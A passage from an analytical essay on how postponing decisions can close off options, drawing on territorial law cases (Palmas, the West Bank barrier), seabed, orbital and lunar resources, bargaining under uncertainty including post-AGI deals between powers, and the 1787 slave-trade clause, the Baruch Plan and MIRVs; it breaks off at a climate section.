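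If the thing already has an owner, someone else can gain it through *adverse possession*, which means openly occupying it for long enough without the owner's permission, as the Grahams did. Countries can also lose territory by *acquiescence*, which means staying silent when an owner would normally object. In 1953 the Malay state of Johor told Singapore's colonial government in a letter that it did not claim Pedra Branca, a rock with a lighthouse on it. Malaysia, which Johor had since joined, claimed the rock in 1979. In 2008 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, awarded it to Singapore, citing the letter and Malaysia's failure to object to Singapore's activities there.

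Meanwhile other people come to rely on the possessor. Banks lend against the land, families buy houses on it, and neighbouring countries sign agreements with whoever runs it. Most of these people have done nothing wrong, and a judge who restores the land to an earlier claimant will harm them too.

### The Island of Palmas

The best-known international case concerned Palmas, or Miangas, a small island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. A Spanish explorer probably saw it in October 1526. In 1898 Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States, and the treaty's boundary lines included the island. When General Leonard Wood visited it for the United States in 1906, he found that the Dutch considered it theirs. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Island of Palmas Case (U.S. v. Netherlands)* (1928), the Swiss lawyer Max Huber, as sole arbitrator, awarded it to the Netherlands.

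The Dutch evidence was modest. From 1677 the Dutch East India Company had contracts with the princes who ruled the island. Officials later listed 88 taxpayers there, each owing one florin. They delivered a coat of arms in 1896, and a Dutch warship visited twice in 1898. Huber admitted that the record had considerable gaps, and an official who went there in 1895 thought he was the first colonial official to do so. But the United States could not show that Spain had governed the island at all. Huber held that a continuous and peaceful display of authority "is as good as a title".

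Huber was willing to suppose that, under the law of the 1520s, Spain came to own an island merely by seeing it. Even so, Spain had to maintain its title as the law changed, and by the nineteenth century that meant governing the island. If discovery gave Spain only an *inchoate* title, a claim that still has to be completed, Spain should have completed it by occupying the island within a reasonable time.

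Spain made no recorded protest against Dutch rule in the area after 1666, and Huber thought this silence would have ended any treaty rights it had. The Netherlands also said nothing when the United States sent it the 1898 treaty, but he held that a country that actually governs a place doesn't lose it by failing to object. So during a wait, a claimant without possession has to keep protesting, while the possessor can mostly carry on as before.

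Huber added that a few flags and a coat of arms would have outweighed a claim based on an old discovery, even if the rest of the Dutch evidence had failed. When in doubt, he preferred the arrangement that already gave some protection to the rights of the inhabitants and other countries. This argument rests on people's reliance on the existing arrangement, although the islanders' own wishes played no part in the decision.

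### The critical date and the rule against force

Huber had to decide who had owned Palmas in December 1898, and he refused to consider anything that happened after 1906, when the dispute arose. Lawyers call this cut-off the *critical date*. Acts after it count only if they continue what a country was already doing and are not meant to improve its legal position. In 2002 the International Court of Justice applied the rule to Ligitan and Sipadan, two islands off Borneo that Indonesia and Malaysia both claimed. The judges set the critical date at 1969, so the diving tourism that Malaysia later allowed on Sipadan did not help its case. Malaysia won because of what it and its predecessors had done earlier, such as regulating the collection of turtle eggs.

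A critical date is useful only once a dispute has visibly begun, so a possessor has a reason to avoid an open dispute. It also restrains judges more than anyone else. Even if a court disregards a hotel built after the critical date, the hotel is still there and its staff still depend on it.

The rule against acquiring territory by force is broader. Countries could once gain land by conquest, but the UN Charter of 1945 prohibits force against another state's territory, and the General Assembly declared in 1970 that nobody should recognise territory gained that way. Other countries enforce this mainly by withholding recognition, which may take decades to have any effect. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states in 1940, and they regained their independence in 1991. But India took Goa from Portugal by force in 1961, and Portugal accepted the result thirteen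 years later. The rule doesn't stop anyone from peacefully taking what nobody owns, such as minerals on the seabed or the Moon.

### A barrier that Israel called temporary

Israel captured the West Bank from Jordan in 1967. After attacks increased in the early 2000s, it began building a barrier, mostly a fence, along a route largely inside the West Bank. The planned route would leave 16.6 per cent of the territory on the Israeli side, along with 237,000 Palestinians and nearly 320,000 Israeli settlers, about four-fifths of all the settlers. These figures come from the International Court of Justice's 2004 advisory opinion, *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall in the OPT* (Occupied Palestinian Territory).

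Israel argued that the barrier's only purpose was to stop attacks, that it was not a border and would not change the land's legal status, and that it would be unnecessary once the violence ended. Israel said it was "ready and able, at tremendous cost, to adjust or dismantle a fence" as part of a settlement, and had already demolished eight kilometres near one town. The Palestine Liberation Organization replied that Israel was trying to annex the land and had drawn the route to strengthen its settlements. The judges noted Israel's assurance, but they feared a "fait accompli" that "could well become permanent". If it did, they said, it would amount to annexation whatever Israel called it. They found the route unlawful and said that Israel should dismantle the sections inside the territory. Thomas Buergenthal, the American judge, thought the court should have declined the case because it knew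 too little about Israel's security needs.

Israel's Supreme Court had taken a different view nine days before the opinion. It held that the army could build the barrier in the West Bank for security but not to fix a border, and ordered it to change about 30 kilometres of the route near Jerusalem because of the harm to villagers. In 2007 it ordered another change at the village of Bil'in, where planners had drawn the route partly to take in a planned extension of a settlement. The army moved that section in 2011. Israel could therefore move the barrier, as it had claimed, at least where its courts ordered it to.

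Most of the barrier stayed, and building continued. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024), about 465,000 settlers were living in the West Bank by 2023 and another 230,000 in East Jerusalem. That was nearly three-quarters more than the total of about 400,000 that the 2004 figures imply. The judges now found that Israel's policies, including the barrier, amounted to annexation of large parts of the territory. Just Security reports that they held, by eleven votes to four, that Israel's presence was unlawful and had to end as rapidly as possible. Three of the four dissenters jointly objected that annexing some parts did not make the whole occupation unlawful, and that the majority had paid too little attention to Israel's security. Israel rejected the opinion, which is not binding, and maintains that only negotiations can settle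 the territory's future.

A separate dispute over West Bank land registration shows how an old postponement can itself endanger owners. Jordan had registered about 34 per cent of the land before 1967, and Israel then suspended the process. *Court freezes government plan to revive West Bank land registration* (Cregor, 2026) reports that the Israeli government decided to restart it in 2025, saying that this would clarify ownership. Israeli rights groups argue that an occupying power may not permanently decide who owns land, and in September 2026 a Jerusalem court temporarily froze the contract to run the scheme. The Dutch government has warned that Palestinians could lose land if old documents are missing or officials reject them, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands backs ICJ ruling as Israel’s West Bank land registration raises annexation* (2026). Many of the people who could have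 explained those documents have died since registration stopped almost sixty years ago.

### Minerals on the deep seabed

In December 1969 the UN General Assembly tried to keep the deep seabed open for a later decision. It resolved that, until countries agreed on an international system, nobody should exploit the seabed beyond national waters or recognise claims to it. The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. The United States voted against it and did not regard it as binding.

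Countries signed the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982. The International Seabed Authority, which the convention created, has issued about thirty exploration contracts since 2001, but its members have not finished the rules for commercial mining. The United States never joined the convention. It had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, meant to apply until a treaty took effect for the United States, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing under that law.

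The applications are well advanced. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, expected the US ocean agency to decide by mid-December 2026 whether it may explore and mine in international waters (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). A second company's application passed an early stage in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). Conservation groups have sued over the agency's handling of the first application, complaining that the agency published none of the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

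Other countries could refuse to recognise an American licence or to buy the metal, but neither would restore the seabed. The potato-sized nodules that companies want to collect grow only a few millimetres every million years. Tracks from a small mining test in 1979 were still visible more than forty years later.

### Orbits and radio frequencies

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, keeps the register of who may use which radio frequencies from which orbits. An operator's government files a plan, and anyone who files later generally has to avoid interfering with it. To discourage hoarding, the agency requires operators to start using the frequencies within seven years of filing. A large constellation must have 10 per cent of its satellites in orbit within two years of that deadline, half within five and all within seven.

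A filing gives an operator priority without ownership, but the operator can keep its place indefinitely by replacing old satellites. In early 2026 SpaceX had nearly 10,000 working satellites, about two-thirds of all those in the world. It owes this lead mostly to cheap rockets, and its competitors were free to file and launch too. Still, a country that builds its first constellation in 2040 will have to design it around whatever is already there. Buying out an earlier user can also be expensive. In 2025 SpaceX agreed to pay about $17 billion for radio licences held by EchoStar.

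Governments have sometimes reserved part of a resource for latecomers. Many poorer countries feared that richer ones would fill the geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. So in 1988, members of the International Telecommunication Union agreed to reserve at least one position for every country in certain frequency bands. The drawback is that some positions stay empty for years when companies elsewhere could be using them.

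### The Moon and asteroids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body, including "by means of use or occupation". On paper, no country can gain territory there the way the Netherlands gained Palmas. But a 2015 US law lets American citizens own and sell what they extract from the Moon or an asteroid, though the United States claims no sovereignty over either. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch without owning the ocean. The comparison is weaker for ice in a lunar crater, because the ice doesn't replenish itself as fish stocks can, and a company that removes all of it has taken most of what made the crater valuable.

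In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, in one case for a dollar, mainly to establish that such sales are legal. The same year the United States launched the Artemis Accords, which more than sixty countries have signed, though not China or Russia. Signatories accept that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. They can also declare temporary safety zones around their operations, where others should give notice and avoid harmful interference. The zones make sense because a rocket landing nearby could blast equipment with dust.

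Temporary zones could still become permanent in practice, because the best sites are scarce. The astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a country could lay a radio telescope along one of the few ridges near the lunar poles that are almost always in sunlight, and ask everyone else to keep away. The country would control the ridge without claiming it. MacAskill, who would prefer to delay large-scale settlement, raises a bigger worry in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. A country or company with a temporary technological lead, he warns, could make that lead permanent by taking resources elsewhere in the solar system, since the Sun gives out at least a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. He adds that it is unclear which private uses of space would breach the treaty.

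### Paying for investment without giving away ownership

Letting early possession settle ownership also has advantages. Few companies will pay to map an ore deposit if a latecomer can then take it. Possession is also easy to see, so people who respect it have less to fight about than people who argue over whose ancestors arrived first. A rule that nobody may use a resource until everyone agrees could leave it idle for generations.

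But rewarding possession also encourages people to race for it and entrench themselves. If ten companies compete for a deposit worth £100 million, each might spend up to £10 million to get there first, and their combined spending could equal the deposit's full value.

Digging in can be just as wasteful. Suppose a company holds a disputed site worth £300 million and has an even chance of keeping it, so its position is worth £150 million. It could spend £100 million on buildings that add only £80 million to the site's value. If judges are reluctant to move a company that has built so much, the buildings might raise its chance of keeping the site to 80 per cent. Its position would then be worth, in millions,

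0.8 × (300 + 80) − 100 = 204.

The company will build, even though doing so wastes £20 million. If judges ignore buildings put up after a critical date, the company's chance stays at 50 per cent and it has no reason to waste the money. But it then has no reason to put up useful buildings either, unless it will get its money back if it has to leave.

| Buildings that cost £100m | Judges favour whoever has built (£m) | Judges ignore new buildings, no refund (£m) | Judges ignore new buildings, cost refunded (£m) |
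|---|---|---|---|
| Add £80m to the site | 204 | 90 | 140 |
| Add £150m to the site | 260 | 125 | 175 |

The company builds whenever the figure is above 150. It puts up the useful buildings and leaves out the wasteful ones only in the last column. This works if the winner of the site can afford the refund and can check what the buildings really cost. Otherwise the company may stay on the site because of the refund it is owed.

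The Seabed Authority has another way to reward exploration. A company from a rich country that wants to look for nodules can offer two areas of equal estimated value. The Authority reserves one for developing countries, and the company profits from its surveys of the other.

### Whether anyone can move the possessor

Before agreeing to a wait, a claimant can ask who, if anyone, will be able to remove the possessor when it ends, and what that would cost. Claimants are often less likely to recover possession than their legal rights would suggest.

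| Possessor | Who could move it | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli settlers in the West Bank | Israel's government; other countries only through sustained pressure | Rehousing up to 465,000 people, more than fifty times as many as Israel removed from Gaza in 2005 |
| A seabed miner with an American licence | US courts or a later US government | Perhaps compensation; nobody could replace the nodules |
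| The largest satellite operator | The government that licenses it | Disruption for millions of customers, though the satellites themselves last only about five years |
| A base beside lunar ice | Its own government, or a rival willing to risk a conflict | Unknown, but higher with every building |

In each case, the government most likely to be able to move the possessor is the possessor's own or the one that licensed it, and that government usually benefits from leaving the possessor in place. A claimant who plans to move the possessor later is therefore relying on a foreign government to change its mind, so it helps to get a court-enforceable promise before the wait begins. The cost of moving the possessor also needs to be estimated for the end of the wait. In October 2003, Israel was already describing the cost of moving the barrier as tremendous, when less than 200 kilometres had been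 built.

People can easily put all their effort into establishing who has the better claim and never check whether possession will settle ownership. Spain saw Palmas about 150 years before the Dutch signed their first contracts with its rulers, and Pye's ownership of its fields was not in doubt when the Grahams' agreement ran out. Pye could have kept the fields by giving the Grahams written permission to go on grazing.

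## Identify agreements possible only before the outcome is known

Pye lost its fields because somebody else was using them, but people can also lose an option simply by learning how things will turn out. A homeowner can insure a house against fire only while nobody knows whether it will burn; no insurer will cover a house that is already on fire.

Suppose two farmers have fields on different soils. In a wet summer one harvests 100 sacks of corn and the other 16, and in a dry summer it is the other way round. The two kinds of summer are equally likely. Each extra sack matters less to a farmer than the one before, so let the value of a harvest be its square root. Each farmer's prospects are then worth

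½ × √100 + ½ × √16 = 7,

the same as a certain 7² = 49 sacks. If they agree in spring to share whatever grows, each can count on 58. But if both hear a perfect forecast before they agree, the one who is about to harvest 100 sacks has no reason to share them.

### News that arrives too early

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that people who have not yet traded might pay an expert to keep quiet. In its model, people own claims to corn, each of which pays out in only one of two possible futures. If someone announces before they trade which future is coming, claims on the other become worthless. The chance of such an announcement adds a risk about who will be rich to the existing risk about the harvest, and people who dislike risk would rather avoid this added risk.

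This result depends on when the news arrives and whether anyone can use it. Hirshleifer found no such loss if people have already traded, and he accepted that news could be worth having if it led people to produce something more useful. Suppose the forecast comes early enough for the farmer with the wrong soil to replant and harvest 64 sacks instead of 16. Even without sharing, each farmer's prospects are then worth 81 certain sacks, more than the 58 from sharing without the forecast. If the farmers sign the sharing agreement first and hear the forecast afterwards, each gets 82, provided the unlucky farmer still replants when half the extra corn goes to the neighbour.

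Quasi-option value is never negative for someone deciding alone, but a forecast can leave the two farmers worse off, because neither can ignore it when the other has heard it too.

### Choosing rules without knowing one's place

The economist John Harsanyi (1955) and the philosopher John Rawls (1971) used the same kind of ignorance to ask what a fair society would be like. They imagined people choosing its rules behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing which position they would occupy. Suppose one set of rules gives half the people a welfare of 90 and the other half 30, while another gives everyone 50. Harsanyi thought people behind the veil should maximise their expected welfare, so they would choose the first, which averages 60. Rawls thought they should make the worst position as good as possible, so they would choose the second.

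Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, points out that real negotiators know who they are but may still not know who will gain from a rule, and that the design of a constitution can add to this uncertainty. Some people hope that making rules last will add to it. George Mason told the American constitutional convention of 1787 that within a few years the descendants of the rich would be spread among the lowest classes, so even selfish delegates should protect everyone. Vermeule doubts that this works well. Uncertainty makes selfish people fairer only if it concerns something they already care about, and people who care mostly about the next few years can ignore what happens to their descendants. Delegates from large and small states often bargained for their short-term interests anyway.

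### Three kinds of deal

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that the period before an intelligence explosion may be the last time people are deeply and equally ignorant about outcomes that will matter for a very long time. It describes deals about who will get more resources, how many resources there will be, and which moral views are right.

The United States and China might agree to divide future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise take almost everything.

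A deal about the total works like ordinary insurance. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units of wealth if resources in space come up for private sale and 10 if they do not, with equal chances. Annie does not mind risk, so she values her prospects at 55. Bob is cautious and values his at 32. If he promises her 30 units if the sale happens, and she promises him 8 if it does not, his prospects become worth about 35 to him and hers 66 to her.

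In a hypothetical deal about morality, Ava and Ben each have 50 units of resources. Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a theory such as totalism is right, in which case resources would do a hundred times as much good. Ben promises to give her all of his units if the theory turns out to be right, and she promises to give him 6 of hers if it does not. Ben gains slightly on average, and Ava nearly doubles the good she can expect to do. Forethought suggests that a future AI model they both trust could decide whether the theory is right, though they would first have to agree on the model and the wording of the question.

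### Ten thousand units or one

Forethought considers the deal between great powers the most promising, and also the hardest to bring about. In its example, two powers are competing for a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. To a power with a chance p of winning, the gamble is worth

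p × log₁₀ 10,000 + (1 − p) × log₁₀ 1 = 4p,

the same as a certain 10⁴ᵖ units. At even odds that is 100 units. An equal split would give each power 5,000, which is fifty times as much. A power will accept an equal split as long as

4p ≤ log₁₀ 5,000 ≈ 3.70, or p ≤ 92.5%.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Would both accept an equal split? |
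|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | Yes |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | Yes |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | No |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | No |

Some deal remains possible until the outcome is certain, but at 99 per cent the weaker side can hope for 880 units at most.

Waiting can leave both powers worse off even if they are sure to reach a deal eventually. Suppose the stronger side has an 80 per cent chance today, and that in a year this will be either 95 or 65 per cent, both equally likely. Whenever they sign, each side gets the least it would accept plus half of what is left. Signing today splits the 10,000 units 5,789 to 4,211. Waiting gives the stronger side either 8,154 or 5,187, a gamble it values at 6,503. The weaker side values its own gamble at 2,981. The stronger side would therefore rather wait than accept 5,789, but the weaker side can offer it 6,600 today and keep 3,400, which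 both prefer to waiting.

These results depend heavily on how much the powers dislike risk. If, like the farmers, they valued resources by the square root of the amount, the stronger side would refuse an equal split once its chance of winning passed about 70 per cent. A government that valued every unit equally would see no benefit in an equal split, even if both sides were equally likely to win.

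### Bargaining before anyone understands the stakes

In 1494, fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal agreed on a line dividing the newly found lands between them. They had no map of the Americas and did not consult the people who lived there. Forethought says that voluntary deals of this kind improve the prospects of everyone involved and hurt nobody else, but two powers that divide the future may give away what others could have claimed.

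People can also sign away things they do not understand. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of state property. The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher* reports that, of 1,201 Russians surveyed in spring 1994, 30 per cent had sold their vouchers, 46 per cent had invested them, and the rest had given them away or done nothing. Selling was therefore less common than in Forethought's account, in which most people quickly sold theirs for trivial sums and a few insiders became extremely rich. Still, it was hard for anyone to know what they were selling, because the price of a voucher had ranged from 3,600 to 42,000 roubles in less than a year.

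According to GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, the prospect of radical change gives people a reason to make agreements in advance, but also makes those agreements harder to draft.

### When the stronger side can break the deal

Suppose the two powers agree on an equal split at even odds, and one later learns that it would have a 99 per cent chance of winning if the race resumed. Keeping the deal gives it 5,000 units, while breaking it is worth 9,120. It would gain by breaking the deal once its chance passed 92.5 per cent, which is also the point at which it would have refused to sign had it known its odds, so signing early adds very little without enforcement.

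Sanctions and a bad reputation would hardly deter a power that was about to control nearly everything. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace, inspect each other and punish small breaches before either could win with a single large one. They could also build AI systems that enforce the terms automatically, or a joint force controlled by such systems. But the decisive technology might be easy to develop in secret, and leaders may not trust untested machines with their countries' survival. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal could hold but is "more hopeful than not".

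Courts enforce private deals mainly over wealth that people already own. In most common-law countries, people generally cannot sign away income from a contract that does not yet exist, so Annie and Bob might be unable to enforce a deal about a future windfall.

### Safeguards and their gaps

A cap on how much anyone can stake, such as Forethought's example of 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources, would limit the damage from a foolish deal. It would sacrifice less of the benefit of a deal than it seems to, because the first units are worth the most to someone who has lost everything. If each of the two powers promised the other a tenth of whatever it won, the winner would have about 9,000 units and the loser about 1,000. At even odds, each would value this deal at about 3,000 units, compared with 100 for no deal and 5,000 for an equal split. But the winner would have to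 hand over its tenth after it had won, when there might be nobody able to force it to.

Arbitrators could also void deals that one party had clearly misjudged. Courts already void contracts made under duress or by serious mistake, and Forethought would consider wider grounds, such as poor judgement given what people could have known at the time. But anyone who loses a bet would like to get out of it, and arbitrators may find it hard to tell a bad decision from bad luck. If losers could get out easily, the deals would no longer insure anyone.

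A more modest treaty could cover only the resources likely to be useful within twenty years, with a promise to negotiate over the rest later. The parties would risk less on their early guesses. But if one side's chance of winning had reached 99 per cent by the time of those later negotiations, it would concede no more than 880 of the next 10,000 units. Both sides would foresee this, and might start racing for a better bargaining position before the treaty expired.

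### What to settle before reflecting

Supporters of a long reflection want to wait for more knowledge, but that knowledge would make deals like these impossible. Forethought suggests limiting early deals to ownership, which would keep some of the benefits of both dealing early and waiting. Two powers could agree on their shares now and leave open whether to settle distant galaxies at all. Even this is a commitment, because people who later concluded that nobody should own a galaxy would have to persuade its owners.

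Ignorance does not always help people agree. *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements* (Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus, 2018) models climate treaties between countries that all face the same uncertain damage. Suppose there are twenty countries, and each gains 1 by polluting but does either 0.1 or 0.5 of damage to every country, with equal chances. A treaty has just enough members to make cutting pollution worth their while. That is ten if the damage is low, two if it is high, and four if the countries know only the average and are indifferent to risk. If they learn the damage before signing, the treaty is smallest when the damage is worst, and the total loss from pollution, net of the gains from polluting, averages 86, compared with 80 if they sign first.

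For most values the model allows, signing first is better if countries are indifferent to risk, and learning first is better if they dislike risk strongly. Very cautious countries that sign first act as if the damage will be high, so they form a small treaty even when the damage turns out to be low. For the two powers, by contrast, dislike of risk is the reason to sign early. They can insure each other because one will win what the other loses, but countries that all suffer together cannot. *The role of uncertainty and learning*, an earlier paper on climate agreements, concludes that ignorance helps such treaties only in exceptional conditions.

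Before signing early, people can ask what they expect to learn by waiting. If they will mainly learn who has won, they should try to agree before they find out. If they will mainly learn which option would be better for all of them, they should usually wait. If they expect to learn both, they can do as the farmers did and agree to share before the forecast, while staying free to replant.

### Mistaking a deadline for a closing window

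A house seller who says an offer ends on Friday can extend the deadline. Nobody will learn anything on Friday that makes the same sale impossible on Saturday. Someone who says a treaty must be signed this year should be able to name the news that would end the chance of agreement and explain why it is likely to arrive so soon. A summit date or an approaching election may be a good reason to hurry, but it does not make this kind of agreement impossible afterwards.

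Pressure to sign may also mean that one side already knows more than the other. Suppose both powers publicly put their chances at 50 per cent, but one has privately learned that its own chance is only 10 per cent. That power would gain a great deal from an equal split, so it has a strong reason to warn that time is running out. The other power would still do better with the split than without a deal, since 5,000 units is more than the 3,981 its gamble is really worth. But it would be giving its rival 5,000 units when the rival would have settled for 3.

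## Test the judgment against historical postponements

A claim that an option was about to disappear is easier to judge in hindsight. In four well-known cases, people put off a large decision and later found it much harder to make. In each case, we also need to ask whether anyone could really have decided earlier, because if no one could, postponing the decision did not close off an option.

### Twenty more years of the slave trade

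In the summer of 1787, the delegates writing the US Constitution barred Congress from ending the import of enslaved Africans before 1808, and barred anyone from amending that clause in the meantime. James Madison's notes, reproduced in the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Debates in the Philadelphia Convention Over the Foreign Slave Trade* (2025), record how the delegates settled on that date. The first draft would have permanently barred Congress from banning the trade. After several delegates objected, a committee proposed letting Congress act from 1800. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina then proposed 1808 instead. Madison complained that "twenty years will produce all the mischief that can be apprehended," but the change passed by seven states to four.

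The delegates gave way mainly because South Carolina and Georgia threatened to stay out of the Union. They also struck a bargain in which, according to the National Park Service, several southern delegates stopped opposing a rule that let Congress pass trade laws by simple majority. Some delegates also thought time would solve the problem. Roger Sherman of Connecticut observed that abolition was already under way in some states, and his colleague Oliver Ellsworth predicted that slavery "in time will not be a speck in our Country".

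Time had the opposite effect. The delegates had also agreed to count three-fifths of enslaved people when dividing up seats in the House of Representatives, so slaveholding states gained votes as their enslaved populations grew. The cotton gin, invented in 1793, made slavery far more profitable. South Carolina had suspended slave imports in 1787 but resumed them in 1803, and ships landed about 40,000 Africans there over the next four years. Congress banned the trade from January 1, 1808. Even so, the enslaved population grew from about 0.7 million in 1790 to about 4 million in 1860, when its market value was roughly $3 billion, about two-thirds of a year's national output. Slavery ended only after a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

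The clause explains only a small part of that growth. If ships brought 100,000 people during the twenty years it protected the trade (estimates vary), and their numbers grew at the same rate as the rest of the enslaved population, about 2.4 per cent a year, they and their descendants would have numbered fewer than 400,000 by 1860, or about a tenth of the total. Congress may have missed a more valuable chance in 1784, when Thomas Jefferson proposed banning slavery in all the western territories after 1800. The ban fell one state short because a New Jersey delegate was ill. By 1860, more than half of all enslaved people lived in states that had joined the Union since 1790.

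The records cannot show whether the delegates could have done better in 1787, because nobody tested the southerners' threat to stay out of the union. James Wilson of Pennsylvania argued that if the southern states would soon stop importing slaves anyway, as some southerners had suggested, they would hardly refuse to join a union that might forbid it. John Dickinson of Delaware also doubted the threat. Pinckney then admitted that he did not expect South Carolina to stop any time soon. The historian Paul Finkelman has argued that the northerners conceded too easily. George Mason of Virginia, who had attacked the trade most fiercely, refused to sign the finished Constitution (Liberty Fund, 2022).

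### The atomic bomb in 1946

At the start of 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had very few. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority to run every part of the nuclear industry that could contribute to a weapon. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the committee's report, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory. In June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to a United Nations commission.

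The two sides disagreed about what should happen first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the United States would have given up its bombs in stages, as each part of the control system came into operation. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb before any controls and to keep its veto. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members backed a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

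General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviets would need another ten or twenty years to build a bomb. They tested one in August 1949. From then on, an agreement would have had to disarm two powers and account for bomb material that each had made in secret. It would also have had to cover more weapons. *US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1990) lists 9 weapons for American bombers in 1946, 200 in 1949 and 1,755 in 1955.

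Stalin would probably have refused any version of the plan that Washington could accept. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his cables with Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, from late 1946, reports that he agreed to add inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal after a Soviet physicist warned that their side looked weak because it seemed to oppose inspection altogether. That concession would make sense even if he was not ready to bargain and only wanted to deny the Americans a propaganda victory. Andrei Gromyko, who had led the Soviet side in the commission, later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, likewise finds no sign that the Soviets meant to negotiate seriously.

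The Carnegie Endowment (2005) puts more of the blame on Washington. President Truman and Baruch would not compromise, and the secretary of state, James Byrnes, treated the bomb as a trump card. Both accounts can be true. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government would take the risks the other required. If so, a faster or more generous offer would probably have failed as well, and we can learn little from the famous missed chance of 1946 about the harm done by delay.

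### Several warheads on one missile

In the late 1960s, American engineers were learning to put several nuclear warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. These systems are called *MIRVs* (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles). For a short time, a ban would have been fairly easy to check because satellites and radar could detect flight tests. But once a country had tested enough, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or several.

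The United States made its first test in August 1968. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reports that by June 1969 the country had flown seven tests on its main land-based missile and planned another 21 over the following year. The Soviet Union was well behind. Gerard Smith, the chief American arms negotiator, wanted to propose that both sides stop where they were, but President Nixon would not let him. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, hoped the new technology would restore American superiority.

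The Nixon administration also had to satisfy a Congress that wanted a ban on MIRVs, missiles that carry several independently targeted warheads. In April 1970 it offered the Soviets a ban that covered testing and deployment but not production, and that required inspectors on Soviet soil, a condition it knew Moscow would refuse. The Soviets proposed banning production and deployment but not testing, which would have let them catch up. In 1972 the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, limited the number of missile launchers but left out MIRVs.

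The effect shows up clearly in Norris and Cochran's figures for missiles on land and in submarines.

| End of year | US missile launchers | Warheads on them | Soviet missile launchers | Warheads on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1,274 | 1,247 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1980 | 1,646 | 7,040 | 2,388 | 6,912 |
| 1989 | 1,592 | 7,592 | 2,305 | 10,092 |

Over twenty years, the number of American launchers fell by 7 per cent while the number of warheads on them more than quadrupled. The number of Soviet warheads increased eightfold. Including bombers, the total number of American warheads rose from 4,986 to 12,477 and the Soviet total from 1,815 to 11,320. The Soviet figures are probably somewhat too high because they were calculated as if each missile carried as many warheads as it could.

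MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. If an attacker aims two warheads at each enemy silo to be sure of destroying it, ten single-warhead missiles can destroy five silos, while ten missiles with ten warheads each can destroy fifty. In the United States, the growth in Soviet warheads caused years of alarm about a "window of vulnerability", but Podvig (2008) argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the danger was not real.

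In 1974 Kissinger told reporters he regretted not having considered more carefully at the start of the talks what "a MIRVed world" would be like. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon does not accept this as an excuse, pointing out in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) that Kissinger sent Nixon a memo in July 1970 explaining that American missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviets had MIRVs too. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, still defended the decision in 1985. The Soviets were adding missiles quickly, Congress was reluctant to pay for more American ones, and MIRVs were a cheap way to keep up.

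Kieninger calls Nixon's first months a unique window of opportunity, but accepts that nobody knows whether Moscow would have agreed to Smith's proposal. A speaker in an interview held by the Boston broadcaster WGBH recalled senior Soviet officials saying they believed their government would have accepted a ban on tests, even though only the Americans had carried any out. Kissinger disagreed. His colleague William Hyland, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the talks, but doubted that Nixon could have made the Pentagon accept a ban and then persuaded the Soviets to agree. Still, the chance of an agreement looks better than in 1946. A ban on tests could have worked without inspectors and had strong support in the Senate. Whether Moscow would have agreed remains uncertain mainly because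 the White House never made an offer that it wanted Moscow to accept.

### A climate target in 1989

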